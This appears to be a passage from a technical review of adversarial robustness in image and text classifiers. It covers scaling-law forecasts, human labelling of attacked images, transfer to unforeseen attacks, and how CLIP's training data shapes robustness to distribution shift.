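
Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90% robust accuracy, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect pictures. That would take 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors about 3,000 years, and is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network. Under the scaling law, this computation would go to training a network with almost three trillion parameters on 45 trillion pictures, and the predicted accuracy would still be just under 89%.

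The computation required grows this quickly because the exponents are small. If the network and the dataset grow in the best proportion, ten times as much computation removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor. Halving that loss takes nearly 400 times as much computation.

The 90% plateau is uncertain. None of the runs used pictures with an FID below 1.65, so the estimate extrapolates in quality as well as in size and quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated equation, in which flaws in the pictures limit how much each additional picture can help. Under this equation, robust accuracy levels off at about 87% with perfect pictures and around 80% with pictures from the best generator. The second figure is several points lower than under the simpler law. Both equations fit the existing runs well, so those runs can't settle which plateau is right.

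### Other fits, other forecasts

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted a separate law. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, attack steps and training lengths, some of them with a million synthetic pictures. They then took the best robust accuracy at each level of computation and found

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times \text{computation}^{\,0.01}$$

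Under this law, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The law explains 76% of the variation over a hundredfold range of computation, but it is a poor guide far beyond that range. Its exponent is rounded to 0.01, and an unrounded value of 0.005 or 0.015 would make the relative gain from ten times the computation 1.2% or 3.5%. The equation also has no ceiling, so it can't predict a plateau and would eventually give an accuracy above 100%.

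Both studies find that computation alone is an inefficient way to gain robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues also find that networks trained with synthetic data scaled much better than those trained without it, which fits the large role of data in the other study's law. When they used the published recipe of Gowal and colleagues, they got 59.92% robust accuracy rather than the reported 63.58%. By their own law, closing that gap through computation would take several hundred times more of it. Small details of the training code can evidently matter more than a large increase in scale, which is a reason to distrust any law that combines results from different research groups.

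A more recent fit does combine them. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues fitted a straight line to published CIFAR-10 results, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues. On this line, robust accuracy rises by 4.2 points with every tenfold increase in computation. Extended, the line reaches 90% at about $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the earlier forecast.

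This mostly results from the shape of the curve. A straight line can't level off, and this one passes 100% at about $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations. A line and a gentle curve look much the same over the range of existing results, but they differ enough to test at about $10^{23}$ operations, roughly 70 times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network. At that scale, the line predicts 82%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts 78% with the best generator they had.

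Stalder and colleagues also claim to need less computation for the same robustness. Their method adds random noise to each picture and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges, both in training and in use. One of their networks, trained with 50 million synthetic pictures, scored 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version of the attack that allows for the randomness. Its clean accuracy was 90.12%, about three points lower than Bartoldson and colleagues reached with the same design, more pictures and no filter. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of that drop to training differences and the smaller dataset. They also suspect that the filter makes useful gradients harder for an attacker to find, which would inflate the measured robustness. The result is weak evidence that the forecast was too pessimistic.

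Huang and colleagues' results are a better reason to expect the curve to move. The vision transformer that they aligned with a diffusion model processed about 100 million pictures in training, a fifth as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and came within two points of its robust accuracy. The constants in the scaling law describe WideResNets trained with one recipe, and they can differ for another network or method. But a single result at one scale doesn't show whether Huang and colleagues' method would level off at a higher robust accuracy.

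### When people also get it wrong

A plateau below 100% could mean that networks can't learn the task, or that some of the test pictures have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the attacked versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and later labelled the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, also labelled the attacked versions.

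The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, such as a bird in place of a cat, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest of the invalid pictures showed no clear object.

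| | All 10,000 pictures | After removing the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network has 7,371 correct answers in both columns, out of 10,000 in the first and 9,273 in the second, so its accuracy rises only because the total is smaller. Invalid pictures explain only 28% of its failures. In the other 1,902 failures, people could still find the right answer, and after the correction the network remains 17 points below human accuracy.

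The human scores are rough. All three participants belonged to the research team, so they knew the dataset well. They labelled only the pictures the network got wrong, and the estimate assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 perfectly. More importantly, the attack targeted the network, not the participants, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for the network.

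People would also make some of these errors without the attack. The participants' accuracy averaged 25% lower on attacked pictures than on the originals. Since they labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Without any attack, people would probably still lose roughly three or four of the 9.5 points missing from the human score.

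This weakens an argument by Bartoldson and colleagues, who take the similarity between the human score and the plateau for perfect pictures as a sign that invalid pictures cause the plateau. The human score includes ordinary mistakes, and if people could recognise every valid picture, the limit would be 92.7%. The researchers' other equation puts the plateau at 87%. The near-perfect match is therefore partly luck, although the estimates are close enough to make the explanation plausible.

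The study gives a first estimate of how many pictures can lose their correct label within the attack limit, which the theorems about unlimited data left open. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share appears to be about 7%. It could be higher, because nobody checked whether other allowed changes would make the correct label wrong for the pictures that the network got right. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also describes CIFAR-100 pictures in which changes within the same limit made both a model and people see a road instead of a house, or a mountain instead of the sea.

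Reaching the human score wouldn't make a network see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that four robust classifiers predicted individual people's choices about half the time, which was chance level. The majority answer of other participants predicted those choices at least 85% of the time. On pictures designed to make other models disagree, the classifiers did better than chance but worse than other people.

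Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned at least 90% probability to a chosen class, such as cat. They then estimated in how many independent directions such images vary. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions, while the images generated for a standard network vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks they tested, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues, the number was about 250. Most of the images that these networks classify with this much confidence look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have fewer directions, but this correlation doesn't show that reducing the number would make a network robust.

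### Which limits could different data move?

The forecasts combine limits with different causes. One is compute, and the source of the data could greatly change how much is needed. Under the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, reaching 80% robust accuracy would take about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations with their best generator but only $6 \times 10^{21}$ with perfect pictures. This roughly thousandfold reduction would bring 80% within a few times the compute used for their best network. The last few points before the plateau would remain out of reach, because even with perfect pictures, 89% would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

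Errors in the benchmark are a separate limit that no training data can remove. Some attacks change a picture so much that people no longer recognise the original object, and a network that labels such an invalid picture as people would is marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these pictures from the test and designing attacks that keep the original object recognisable. They also found that the weaker attack used in training can produce invalid pictures, such as a horse that could pass for a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to label that picture a horse, which may be one reason it loses clean accuracy. More pictures won't solve this if the same attack makes a similar share of them invalid.

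The remaining limit is the floor set by the generator, which accounts for the difference between 84% and 90% in the simpler law. A different data source could move this floor more directly than the other limits. New photographs could supply what CIFAR-10's training pictures leave out, and so could a generator trained on a wider collection, if its pictures suit the task.

FID may not measure the property that matters. Bartoldson and colleagues lowered image quality mainly by using fewer denoising steps, which may change the variety of the images as well as their realism. A direct test would be to train the same networks on millions of new, carefully labelled photographs of the ten classes and see whether the floor falls. Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 web images, only a tenth as many as in the smallest dataset behind the scaling law.

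## Does robustness carry over to attacks missing from training?

The scaling laws predict robustness to the kind of attack used in training, but a real attacker can choose a different kind. Adding photographs doesn't widen the range of alterations that adversarial training covers, so more data can help against other attacks only if what the network learns from the covered alterations also works against them. Experiments show that it often does to some extent, but how much varies a lot with the network, the training attack and the new attack.

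### Two limits that only partly overlap

A simple test on CIFAR-10 is to train a network with the per-pixel limit of 8/255 and then attack it with the Euclidean limit of 0.5. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. If the Euclidean attacker moves $n$ values equally, each one moves by

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An attack that spreads its change evenly over all 3,072 values moves each one by 2.3 steps on the 255-step scale, well within the limit used in training. If it changes only 100 values, each moves almost 13 steps, which is over the limit. The change per value exceeds the limit when the attack alters fewer than 254 values, or about 8% of the picture. Per-pixel training therefore covers faint changes spread over the whole picture but not strong changes to a small part of it.

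The same applies to ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues trained with a limit of 4/255 per value and tested with a Euclidean limit of 2. The crossover there is at about 16,000 of the 150,528 values in a picture, because a change of Euclidean size 2 spread evenly over that many values alters each by about 4/255.

### More pictures with the same training attack

Huang and colleagues trained all their networks only on per-pixel attacks, so their results under the Euclidean limit show whether more training images help against an attack missing from training. The table compares pairs of these networks, all tested with AutoAttack.

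| Comparison | Change in accuracy under the trained attack | Accuracy under the untrained Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 1 million pictures: 400 to 800 epochs | +0.6 | 66.70% to 66.72% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10: 1 million pictures (800 epochs) to 20 million (2,400 epochs) | +3.4 | 66.72% to 70.25% |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million pictures to WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million | +3.4 | 70.25% to 69.78% |
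| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2: 20 million pictures (500 epochs) to 50 million (2,000 epochs) | +4.9 | 70.08% to 72.00% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B: no synthetic pictures to 4 million | +4.9 | 40.01% to 43.54% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16: no synthetic pictures to 4 million | +3.3 | 53.26% to 50.75% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the training data from 1 million to 20 million pictures raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack, which was missing from training, by 3.5 points. This is the best CIFAR-10 evidence here that more data helps against such an attack. Longer training probably explains little of the gain, because doubling the epochs on 1 million pictures barely changed accuracy under the attack. About one point of the gain came from better accuracy on unaltered pictures. The rest came from greater resistance to the attack, which broke 24.7% of the test pictures with 1 million training pictures and 22.2% with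 20 million.

The WideResNet-70-16 did better against the attack used in training and slightly worse against the Euclidean attack, which was missing from training. It was larger and trained on more pictures, so either difference could be responsible. The vision transformer improved on both attacks when it went from 20 million to 50 million pictures, though it also trained for four times as many epochs. A redesigned WideResNet-70-16, trained on the same 50 million pictures, gained another 0.4 points on the attack used in training and lost another 1.1 on the Euclidean attack. Changing a network's design can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions even when the data stays the same.

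In the two ImageNet comparisons, which change only the training pictures, synthetic pictures raised ConvNeXt-B's Euclidean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered ViT-B/16's by 2.5. Each accuracy is an average of three runs, and the largest standard deviation was about one point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although three runs are few.

Without synthetic pictures, the two networks were only 2.2 points apart on the attack used in training but 13 points apart on the Euclidean one, a larger difference than either effect. More pictures of the same kind often help against a related attack, but they can also hurt, and accuracy under the attack used in training is a poor predictor of which will happen.

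Aligning the classifier with a diffusion model's features had a more consistent effect. In all nine of the main comparisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it raised Euclidean accuracy more than it raised accuracy under the trained attack. With 1 million CIFAR-10 pictures, for example, the gains were 2.5 and 0.7 points. On ImageNet, alignment also removed the harm from synthetic pictures. The aligned ViT-B/16 had 55.4% Euclidean accuracy without them and 55.8% with them. Alignment may have these effects because the diffusion features come from pictures with random noise rather than pictures altered by the training attack, which makes the classifier less likely to specialise in that attack.

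### Fog, snow and warped pictures

The Euclidean test is fairly mild, because some of the changes it allows resemble the training attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with six attacks that differ more from the training attack. One limits the sum of all the changes to a picture, one warps the picture, and one alters it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The other three add fog, snow or a noisy texture, adjusted to mislead the classifier as much as possible. Random versions of the new attacks barely affected classifiers, so a test with ordinary simulated weather would miss most of their vulnerability to these attacks.

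For each attack $A$, Kang and colleagues measure a network's accuracy at six strengths and compare it with networks that did train on that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)$ is the network's accuracy at strength $\epsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training on attack $A$ achieved at that strength. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack. A single network usually scores below 100 even on the attack it trained on, because the comparison uses the best network at each strength.

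The networks all had the same design and trained on the same pictures from 100 of the ImageNet classes, but with different attacks. The limits in the table are in steps on the 255-step scale.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Score on the training attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | – | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
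| Per-pixel, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, limit 1,200 | 82.3% | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| Euclidean, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Euclidean, limit 4,800 | 68.3% | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Some robustness carries over. Per-pixel training with a limit of 4 tripled the average score on unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Increasing the limit from 4 to 16 raised the score on the training attack by 17 points, but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by 5 points and clean accuracy by 9. Anyone who looked only at the score on the training attack would therefore pick the network with a limit of 16, which is worse on both unforeseen attacks and clean images.

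Stronger per-pixel training also reduced robustness to the Euclidean attack, from a score of 73.6 with a limit of 4 to 41.9 with a limit of 32. Euclidean training carried over better, since the network trained with the largest Euclidean limit still scored 80.4 on the per-pixel attack. Euclidean training with a limit of 1,200 also beat per-pixel training with a limit of 8 on both clean accuracy and unforeseen attacks. All these networks trained on the same pictures, so the differences came from the choice of training attack.

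The best average score on unforeseen attacks, 50.7, means roughly half the accuracy that training on each attack would have given. Part of that shortfall may come from the benchmark's largest distortions, which can be strong enough to confuse people. But leaving them out would make some networks look more robust than they are. One network trained on Euclidean attacks seemed to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

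### New shapes and new colours

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, varied one property of an image alteration at a time. They covered pictures with geometric masks, which are semi-transparent patterns of coloured polygons. Unlike the attacks above, a mask doesn't adapt to the network or the picture.

They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained three versions of it for three more epochs, with masks on half of the pictures. The first version's masks had a single pattern of triangles in one colour scheme, and the second version's had the same pattern in two colour schemes. The third version's masks had a random choice of 48 patterns in the same two colour schemes. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly without the mask but wrongly with it.

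All three fine-tuned networks largely resisted masks made of new shapes. Masks of pentagons or 20-sided polygons, in a familiar colour scheme, had success rates below 16% against these networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against the original network. Changing the number of polygons also made little difference. The fine-tuned networks also handled a mask rotated by 45 degrees, but that test was easier, because the same mask fooled the original network on only 25.8% of pictures.

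The network fine-tuned on a single pattern also classified most images correctly under a denser pattern of hexagons at twice the opacity. In a test with ten easily distinguished classes, this mask reduced the original network's accuracy from 99.9% to 26.2%, while the fine-tuned network scored 87.2%. Six people averaged 93.3% on samples of 25 pictures each. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently did better than every network, but at two lower opacities the fine-tuned network scored slightly higher (99.1% against 97.3%, and 97.4% against 96.0%). With so few human answers, those differences could easily be due to chance.

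New colours were harder. The network trained on one colour scheme did worse on masks with a second scheme, and training on both schemes reduced the problem. All three networks did worse on a third scheme absent from their training data, although performance dropped less for the two trained on more than one scheme. When both the shape and the colours were new, the network trained on random patterns beat the others by 18%.

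The number of examples can't explain this difference between shape and colour. Each network saw about two million masked pictures, and the first network's masks all had the same shapes and colours. It still learned to handle other shapes but not other colours. It may have learned to ignore the mask's particular colours, which would work for any shape in those colours but fail when the colours change.

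A dataset therefore doesn't need to contain every variation of an attack, but it isn't easy to tell in advance which ones it can leave out. Adding even one more colour scheme helped with the third, whereas more pictures with familiar masks probably wouldn't help much.

### What wider coverage costs

Kang and colleagues also trained networks on more than one attack at once, and report that this does not easily improve robustness to unforeseen attacks. Hou and Liu similarly judge that other groups' attempts to cover several kinds of attack have brought limited gains. They attribute this to conflicts between attacks, since training against one can make a network less resistant to another.

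Hou and Liu varied only the strength of one kind of attack, but their experiments show how such a conflict can arise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of several limits on how much the attack could change each pixel, then tested every network at all of those limits with a 20-step attack.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
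|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Randomly chosen limits | 87.59% | 83.78% | 67.01% | 39.21% |

A network trained against attacks at 1/255 was about half as robust at 8/255 as one trained at 8/255, so some of what it learned from weak attacks carried over to strong ones. In the other direction, the network trained at 8/255 was 6.5 points less accurate under the 1/255 attack than the one trained at 1/255. This is more surprising, because an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can make every change that is possible at 1/255. Even on clean images, the network trained at 8/255 was less accurate than the other network was under the 1/255 attack.

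Compared with training at 8/255, training on randomly chosen limits raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 3.9. Choosing a fixed limit between 4/255 and 8/255 would have a similar effect. A straight line between the results for those two limits gives 37.9% accuracy at 8/255 for a network with the same clean accuracy, and training on random limits gave 39.2%. So random limits mostly traded robustness for clean accuracy, with a gain of perhaps one point beyond the existing trade-off.

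Hou and Liu's network, which takes the attack limit as an input, handled limits it hadn't trained on. At 7/255, it had 51.4% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the best network trained at a fixed limit. But its training included both 4/255 and 8/255, so this only shows that it can handle strengths between two it trained on, for the same attack.

The mask experiment suggests that networks can sometimes be trained on a wider range of attacks with little further loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 80.0% to between 75% and 77% for all three networks, so going from one pattern in one colour scheme to 48 patterns in two schemes lowered it by at most two more points. Most of the loss was already present with one pattern, and the extra training itself may have caused it, since Zimmerli and colleagues report no network fine-tuned for the same time without masks. Fixed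 masks may also be easier to train against than attacks that adapt to the network.

### Attacks on text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about language models, neural networks trained to predict text. They turned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into text classifiers, for example to tell spam from ordinary email. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attacks add a short string to the end of a message and leave the rest unchanged.

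Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked messages to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds, and therefore with fewer examples, but used more computation.

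Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image results. The type of attack may explain the difference. A classifier can learn to ignore an added string without losing any of the original evidence, but an attack on pixels can weaken or reverse the features the classifier needs.

In another text experiment, adversarial training did slightly lower clean accuracy. Hou and Liu trained a news article classifier against an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Training with the loosest limit on similarity raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.9% to 23.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.1%. Training with a much stricter limit gave no protection against the strongest attack, under which accuracy was 7.0%.

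Howe and colleagues also tested whether robustness carried over to new ways of choosing the added string. Models of every size trained against a strong attack, which uses the model's gradients, also became robust to a weaker attack that doesn't. Training on random strings was less useful. It reduced the strong attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less.

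Moving the string was a harder test. After training on strings at the end of the message, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through. Small models' gains slowed or stopped as training continued. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, although Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because of its cost.

A string at the beginning may be harder to ignore than one at the end because these models process text from left to right, so only a string at the beginning can affect how they process the rest of the text. A larger model helped when the new attack was similar to the one used in training, but not when it was less similar.

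This matters for predicting whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from additional computation. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, when the computation for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack was new. Larger models took relatively more computation to attack, and if that trend continues, sufficiently large ones could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. But that projection is based on the attack used in training, and the failure against strings at the beginning is a reason to doubt that it also holds for attacks missing from training.

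## Do web-scale datasets teach extrapolation, or do they contain more of the test?

Even when nobody is attacking it, a classifier may have to label images unlike those it was trained on. One trained on photographs might be given a pencil sketch, a chair lying on its side or a blurred snapshot. Such a difference between training and test inputs is called a distribution shift. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web handle several of these shifts much better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. They may have learned to recognise objects in styles absent from their training data, or the web images may already have included those styles.

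### Effective robustness

Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. ImageNet-V2 uses new photographs collected by the original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 classes.

Raw accuracy on these sets is a poor measure of how well a network handles the shift, because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, therefore use effective robustness, a measure that comes from earlier work by Taori and colleagues:

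$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve, fitted to networks trained on ImageNet, that gives the expected accuracy on the shifted set for a given ImageNet accuracy. Most of these networks lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, so one with 75% on ImageNet should score about 63%. CLIP networks, which are trained on captioned web pictures, lose only about 6 points. A CLIP network with 75% on ImageNet would score about 69%, so its effective robustness would be 6 points.

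Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe an existing explanation for why in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together. When the shift is mild, most kinds of picture are about as likely to appear in either test set. A more accurate network rarely misses a picture that a less accurate one gets right. The extra kinds of picture it gets right appear in both sets, so its accuracy is higher on both.

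In experiments that Fang and colleagues cite, training on a random subset of a dataset changed a network's accuracy but not its effective robustness. More images from the same source therefore tend to raise accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test set, but accuracy on the shifted set rises only as much as the higher ImageNet accuracy predicts.

### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

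Teney and colleagues found that this pattern has exceptions. Their main example is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for between one and ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all the networks, the classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on data from a new source.

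The differences between these classifiers were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes each classifier to rely on different features. It was then obvious that accuracy on the new data rose with accuracy on the familiar data up to a point, after which it fell.

This can happen when a cue helps in one dataset and misleads in the other. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, the link between bird type and background is reversed between training and testing. A network that relies on the background does better on pictures like those in training and worse on the rest. The toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues contains the same conflict, but there an attacker reverses the cue.

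Earlier studies mostly compared different network designs, each trained for a fixed time. When Teney and colleagues plotted only their standard classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph, the inverse pattern disappeared. They found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a set of research abstracts from different years.

These results show that choosing a network by its accuracy on familiar data can miss the best one for unfamiliar data. They are weaker evidence about the effect of more data, because Teney and colleagues varied the training but not the number of examples. On the ImageNet test sets, the two accuracies do usually rise together.

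### What makes CLIP robust?

CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when a picture and a caption belong together and less similar when they don't. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it can label ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

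OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million images, about 300 times as many as ImageNet contains. Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, captions in training, phrases in testing, and the loss function that compares images with captions.

To test the role of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained a CLIP network on the pictures with these captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. Both networks were about as robust as other ImageNet networks. In another experiment, they trained a network without a language model on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They trained it first on the pictures alone, and then with any class name that appeared in a caption as the label. Its accuracy was similar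 to CLIP's.

The test phrases and the loss also made little difference. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of pictures using the earlier experiments with random subsets. That left the distribution of the training pictures as the main cause, but it leaves open which property of the distribution matters.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six web sources by training CLIP networks on up to 15 million pictures from each. No source was best on every shift. Stock photos from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps, a collection of pictures from Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. All six sources produced the same trend on ImageNet-V2.

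Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pictures from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Networks trained on the mixture had effective robustness between that of networks trained on Flickr alone and LAION alone. Using all 30 million available pictures from the two sources gave the same trend. A larger mixture can still raise accuracy, but at a given ImageNet accuracy, networks trained on the better single source were more accurate under the shift than networks trained on the mixture.

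A broader comparison also found that the source of the pictures mattered more than their number. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP networks and 127 other networks on ten kinds of variation in ImageNet pictures. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP networks did better on six, including unusual colours, textures and object sizes, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. Networks trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pictures followed the same trend, while those trained on OpenAI's collection followed a different one. Training on LAION made networks more robust to unusual shapes, while training on OpenAI's collection made them more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds.

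### Removing pictures that resemble the test

The web contains many sketches, so CLIP's high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch could come from training on pictures that closely resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the test sketches have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those with no similar training picture.

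To measure the effect of similarity between training and test pictures, the researchers added ImageNet's training set to 200 million LAION pictures. For each test picture, they used another CLIP network's features to find the most similar ImageNet training picture, then removed every LAION picture that was closer to the test picture than that one. The remaining training set was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training set is. They then trained CLIP on it from scratch.

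| Pictures removed from about 201 million | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| 5.7 million closest to ImageNet-R | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| 12.4 million closest to any of six test sets | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Removing the training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on it by 5.4 points. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP therefore kept an advantage of about 31 points over such a network, roughly 85% of its original advantage. The close matches explain only a small part of its robustness.

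Most other sketches stayed in the training data. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and cars. The result doesn't show how well CLIP would classify sketches if it had never seen one.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove every rendition, which they define to include sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. At a strict setting, meant to label at least 98% of the selected pictures correctly, the classifiers selected 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets.

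They then trained CLIP networks on equally large sets with and without renditions. The table shows the average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| 57 million training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
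| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

CLIP trained without renditions was only 45% as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on the random sample. Its effective robustness on them was also far lower, close to that of networks trained on ImageNet. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

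More photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the 2024 comparison with 4 million to 57 million pictures. At every dataset size, networks trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as networks trained on the same number of random pictures. More photographs did help somewhat, because networks trained on more of them needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

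Even the 17.81% may overstate what CLIP can learn about renditions from photographs alone. If 2% of the pictures selected as photographs were something else, the training data still contained more than a million non-photographs, some of which may have been renditions.

The measurements in the 2023 and 2024 studies are compatible, although the 2024 study presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 removal were renditions. CLIP needed training pictures in a similar style to the test sketches, but not close matches to each one. It could therefore generalize from the sketches in its training data to new ones, perhaps by combining sketches of some objects with photographs of others. It was much worse at generalizing from photographs to sketches.

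### Do other styles help with a new one?

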